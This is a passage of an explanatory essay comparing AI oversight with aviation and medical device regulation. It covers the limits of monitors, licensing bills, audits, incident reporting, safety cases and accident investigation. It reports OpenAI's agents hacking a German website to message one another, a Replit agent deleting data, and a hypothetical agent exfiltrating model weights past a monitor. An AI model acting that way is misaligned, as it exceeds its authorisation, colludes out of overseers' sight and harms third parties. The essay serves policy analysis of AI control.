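A monitor could still block particular commands, such as deleting files outside one folder, but it could not reliably predict the effects of every program the agent writes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will finish, and similar limits apply to most questions about what programs do. The monitor would therefore have to restrict what those programs can access while they run.

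Permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful together. A shop's agent that can read customer records and send email could send the records to the wrong person. A monitor could prevent this by blocking email once the agent has opened a record, a rule that software can check. But this rule would also stop the agent from answering customers' emails about their orders, which may be why the shop bought it.

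A vendor might use a second AI model as the monitor, since a model can check messages and plans that no simple rule covers. The second model may catch many errors, but it needs assurance too, and it raises the same problem of unspecified behaviour. The vendor also cannot claim a much lower combined failure rate by multiplying the two models' rates, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, as the separately written programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

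Isolation offers stronger protection for work that stays inside the computer. A company can give a programming agent a temporary copy of its code on a machine with no live data and no connection to other systems. If the agent deletes or breaks anything there, the company can discard the machine. Conventional tests and a human reviewer check the new code before it reaches customers. They could still miss a harmful change, so the finished program still needs ordinary assurance.

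The shop could use the same approach for email. The agent would write replies but have no permission to send them, and an employee would read each one and send it.

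## Licences, audits and accident investigation for AI developers

A shop can limit what its own agent does, but it has to rely on the developer's account of how well it tested the underlying model. Airlines are better placed because outsiders check the aircraft manufacturer's evidence, the FAA can refuse approval, and separate investigators study accidents. In 2025 and 2026 legislators began to build similar institutions for AI. Their laws and bills mostly cover frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful general-purpose models.

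### Approval before release

*Safe before sale* (2023), written by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop and published by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argues for copying the FDA. Its proposal covers foundation models, the large models on which other companies build their products. A developer would have to pass several approval gates during development and release, supplying evidence at each one. Regulators and outside evaluators would have access to the model, and monitoring would continue after release.

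One argument for mandatory vetting of foundation models is that a fault in one can reach every product built on it. Another is that vetting gives regulators more information. Companies tell the FDA a great deal about new devices because they need its permission, whereas an agency that can only request information has to accept what companies choose to provide. In the United States, developers can voluntarily submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the think tank Third Way that argues for mandatory vetting, objects that developers can withdraw at any time.

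The main difficulty is that nobody has a settled test of whether a general-purpose model is safe. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, accepts that checks should be mandatory but proposes that licensed private companies do them, because the tests do not exist yet. The FDA can check whether a program finds bleeding on brain scans, but a general-purpose model has no single task to check. A regulator could still look for particular dangers, such as useful help with making a biological weapon. Passing would mean only that evaluators had not found those dangers, which is a much weaker assurance than an aircraft certificate provides.

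Licensing can also protect established companies, since a start-up has few customers over whom to spread the cost of producing evidence. Legislators can exempt small developers, but the exemption may also cover a small company that modifies a powerful model it has downloaded.

The delay a licence causes depends partly on the regulator's staffing, and CAISI's budget is only $15 million. OpenAI has proposed a federal law that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and that developers could release their models if it missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would therefore let models through by default. Fees could pay for more staff, as they do at the FDA. If the fee were 1% of AI spending, a developer that spent $10 billion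 over three years would pay about $33 million a year, more than twice CAISI's budget.

### Licensing without a licensing law

OpenAI advocated licensing in 2023, but governments later moved towards published safety frameworks, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. In June 2026 the US government began to control AI releases without a licensing law.

On 2 June an executive order called for a voluntary framework for evaluating models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner,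 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system.

An aviation manufacturer can read DO-178C before it starts work, but the White House finalised its framework for AI models on 1 August without publishing it. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, describes a lawsuit by the campaign group Protect Democracy seeking disclosure of the framework and its legal basis. The government's benchmark is also classified. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* points out that a company must take part to find out whether the framework covers its model.

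These actions show that the US government can quickly stop a model that runs on an American company's servers, but not what evidence would satisfy the government. An article in War on the Rocks argues that unpredictable pauses push customers towards Chinese models, and that the United States needs the kind of reviewing body the order was written to avoid. The objection about delay therefore also applies to the present arrangement, and an approval process with published rules might be less disruptive.

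### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with private organisations doing the checking. Schiff had called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

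The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before staff or customers used them. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The draft would also let CAISI enforce limits on how fast companies' models grow in capability. Aviation regulators never needed such a power, because manufacturers chose to change their designs slowly. Emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months, and developers could replace their models several times in that period.

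Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan revised it in November, but the July version details how private checking could work. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model.

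Under that version, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on new findings. If the developer challenged an order, the government would have to justify it. In aviation and under the MONITOR Act, the company has to obtain approval first.

The verifier would judge whether the developer had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it. This is a much looser test than the FAA's. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, an expected loss of $1 billion. If the developer expects $2 billion in benefits, the model could pass if the verifier simply compared the two figures. The FDA also weighs benefits against risks, but patients who accept a device's risk usually hope to gain from it, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm people who never used the model.

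The July version defined a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The Replit deletion was far too small to count. Such a law could reduce the worst risks of agents but do little about the ordinary failures most customers will encounter.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a similar threshold. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that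 this could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now.

### Approval by use

A regulator can approve particular uses of a general-purpose model instead of judging the model itself. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports the argument that this leaves model developers free to experiment, but it favours regulating large developers as companies. Most of the American laws and bills now take that form.

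The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It also has "high-risk" rules that apply to systems for listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, marking exams and border control. The provider of such a system has to manage its risks, document how it works, keep logs and make human oversight possible. For most of the listed uses, the provider checks its own compliance, so the rules are more like American car regulation than FDA review.

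The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing safety laws, such as lifts and toys.

General-purpose agents fit this scheme badly because the Act classifies a system by its intended purpose. A vendor can sell an agent for office work and tell customers not to use it for hiring. If an employer then uses it to rank job applicants, the employer can legally become the provider and take on all of a provider's duties, even though it cannot inspect the model.

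Sector regulators face a similar limit. The FDA could review an agent that starts clinical orders in a hospital, and it would know which mistakes could kill a patient, but it would have no reason to examine the same agent's payroll work. Much office work has no safety regulator, and no agency was responsible for approving Replit's agent before customers connected it to live data. Approval by use therefore suits narrow agents in fields that already have a competent regulator, such as medicine and aviation.

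### Who pays the checker

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also state how much they used outside evaluators, though the law does not require approval or an outside audit. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives nobody the power to stop a release.

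New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and fines, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first state law to do so.

The White House is relying on voluntary commitments instead of law. In September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which sets out these commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may be in place a month before they have common standards to apply. Each company hires its own auditor,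 and an unfavourable audit gives the government no new power to stop a release.

Delegated review in aviation provides a useful comparison, because manufacturers pay those reviewers too.

| Arrangement | Who checks, and who pays them | Evidence the checker sees | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated review in aviation | Reviewers whom the FAA approves and the manufacturer pays | Plans, requirements, code and test results, starting early in the project | FAA, by withholding approval |
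| FRONTIER Act, July version | Verifiers whom the government licenses and the developer hires | Unredacted records at any time | Commerce Secretary, if a catastrophe is imminent |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators | The model, before staff or customers use it | Commerce Secretary |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | Periodic evaluations of the developer and its models | The government, if a listed catastrophe is imminent |
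| California's SB 53 | No outside checker required | Developers publish their own frameworks and reports | Nobody under this law |
| EU high-risk rules, most listed uses | The provider checks itself | The provider's own documents and tests | National authorities, after sale |

Anthropic's draft would forbid payment that depends on an evaluation's results. This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator who gives a bad report may still lose next year's contract. The July FRONTIER Act would have used licences to limit this problem, much as the FAA does by approving reviewers. It would also have required the GAO to report yearly on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. A regulator could go further by assigning each developer a verifier and paying the verifier from a common fee.

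Auditors need a clear standard to check against as well as independence. In aviation, a delegated reviewer can compare a manufacturer's work with the published objectives of DO-178C. An AI auditor can establish whether a company followed its own framework, but a company with a weak framework can easily pass. Regulators also need enough expertise of their own, as the 737 MAX case showed.

### Reporting what went wrong

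In May 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked into a German website and used it as a message board for one another. The public learned of this in September. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet.

Reporting laws would not necessarily have forced an earlier disclosure. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. But these deadlines apply only to incidents that meet the laws' definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state laws generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, though they also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A hijacked website might meet neither condition.

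The EU requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which the European Commission interprets to include serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that neither this interpretation nor the industry code of practice, which contains similar wording, is binding. Settling such definitions can take years. The United States passed a cyber incident reporting law in 2022, and the Institute for Security and Technology found that four years later nobody had settled which incidents companies must report.

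Aviation's confidential reporting system accepts reports of hazards that have harmed nobody. An equivalent for AI could take reports from developers' staff, customers and companies that build agents. Like the aviation system, it would have to protect people who report their own mistakes and be separate from the regulator. The July FRONTIER Act would have sent incident reports to the same official who wrote the rules and licensed the verifiers. At its first meeting in October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force commissioned work on reporting mechanisms, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

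### Safety cases and the Nimrod warning

Safety cases are a way to organise evidence when no standard test exists. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, describes introducing them for the company's models. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, sets out four kinds of argument that a developer could make:

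- **Inability:** the model cannot cause a catastrophe, even if someone tries to make it do so.
- **Control:** the model might be able to, but outside measures would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause a catastrophe but will behave as its developers intend.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that have earned trust judge the model to be safe.

Inability arguments are the easiest to test, but they stop working once models become capable enough. Control arguments then matter more, because they rest on limits that engineers can examine separately from the model.

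Suppose a developer wants to show that an internal coding agent cannot copy the company's model weights to an outside computer. It might argue that the agent has no permission to read the weights, that its machine has no outside connection, and that a monitor would alert staff to any attempt. The evidence would include the network's settings and the results of engineers' attempts to get the weights out. A critic can challenge each of these claims more easily than a general statement that the agent is safe, for example by finding a forgotten connection through a software update server.

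A safety case can also fail completely. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had reached a very hot air duct. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft's recent safety case should have exposed the danger.

In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, explained why the aircraft's safety case had failed. The people preparing it assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they saw their task as documenting its safety. BAE Systems, the contractor, left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without having read BAE's reports. The Ministry of Defence's project team did not manage the work properly.

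Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases renamed "risk cases" so that their authors would look for danger, and kept short enough for the people operating the equipment to use. AI developers are also tempted to argue that a system is safe instead of looking for danger. A company that has announced a release date wants a document that supports releasing on time, and a previous model's good record can make the next one seem safe. A developer could also use today's language models to produce hundreds of pages of plausible argument in an afternoon without adding any evidence.

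OpenAI both writes and judges its safety cases. An outside reviewer with access to the evidence would be a better judge, especially one assigned to argue that the model is dangerous. Appointing a reviewer is not enough, as the example of the Nimrod's independent adviser shows. The reviewer has to read the material, try to refute the argument and have the power to delay the release if the argument fails.

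### An accident investigator for AI

In a 2016 article for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board to investigate serious failures of algorithms, much as the NTSB investigates crashes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, distinguishes between causes in the system itself (such as its training data), causes in its surroundings (such as a malicious instruction on a web page) and errors in how the agent interpreted its task. According to the paper, investigators would need activity logs, documents about the system and information about its tools.

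For an agent that sent customer records to the wrong person, the most useful records would be these:

| Record | What investigators could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Exact versions of the model, its instructions and its settings | Whether a repeated trial uses the same system |
| Each use of a tool, with its time and result | What the agent did, and in what order |
| The messages, files and web pages it read | Whether text from a stranger redirected it |
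| Permissions and monitor alerts | Which limits failed or were missing |
| Earlier tests and complaints | Whether the company already knew of the fault |

Investigators need the model as well as the logs. If the model makes the harmful choice in one of every 1,000 attempts, they would need about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They could not run those trials if the vendor had deleted that version. A law could require vendors to keep old versions for several years, and to preserve every record as soon as an investigation began. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems will require providers to keep automatic logs for at least six months, which may be too short for a fault that nobody notices at first.

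These records contain customers' private messages and developers' trade secrets, so an investigator would need legal power to demand them and would have to follow strict rules on publishing them. Companies may fear that whatever they hand over will be used in a lawsuit. US law reduces this problem in aviation by barring the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, but an AI board could not examine every failed task. It could concentrate on cases with serious harm or an unfamiliar cause, even if nobody was hurt. The German website case would be a good candidate, because it involved agents acting together in a way their developer had not intended. A board that investigated only incidents with at least 50 deaths would not examine it.
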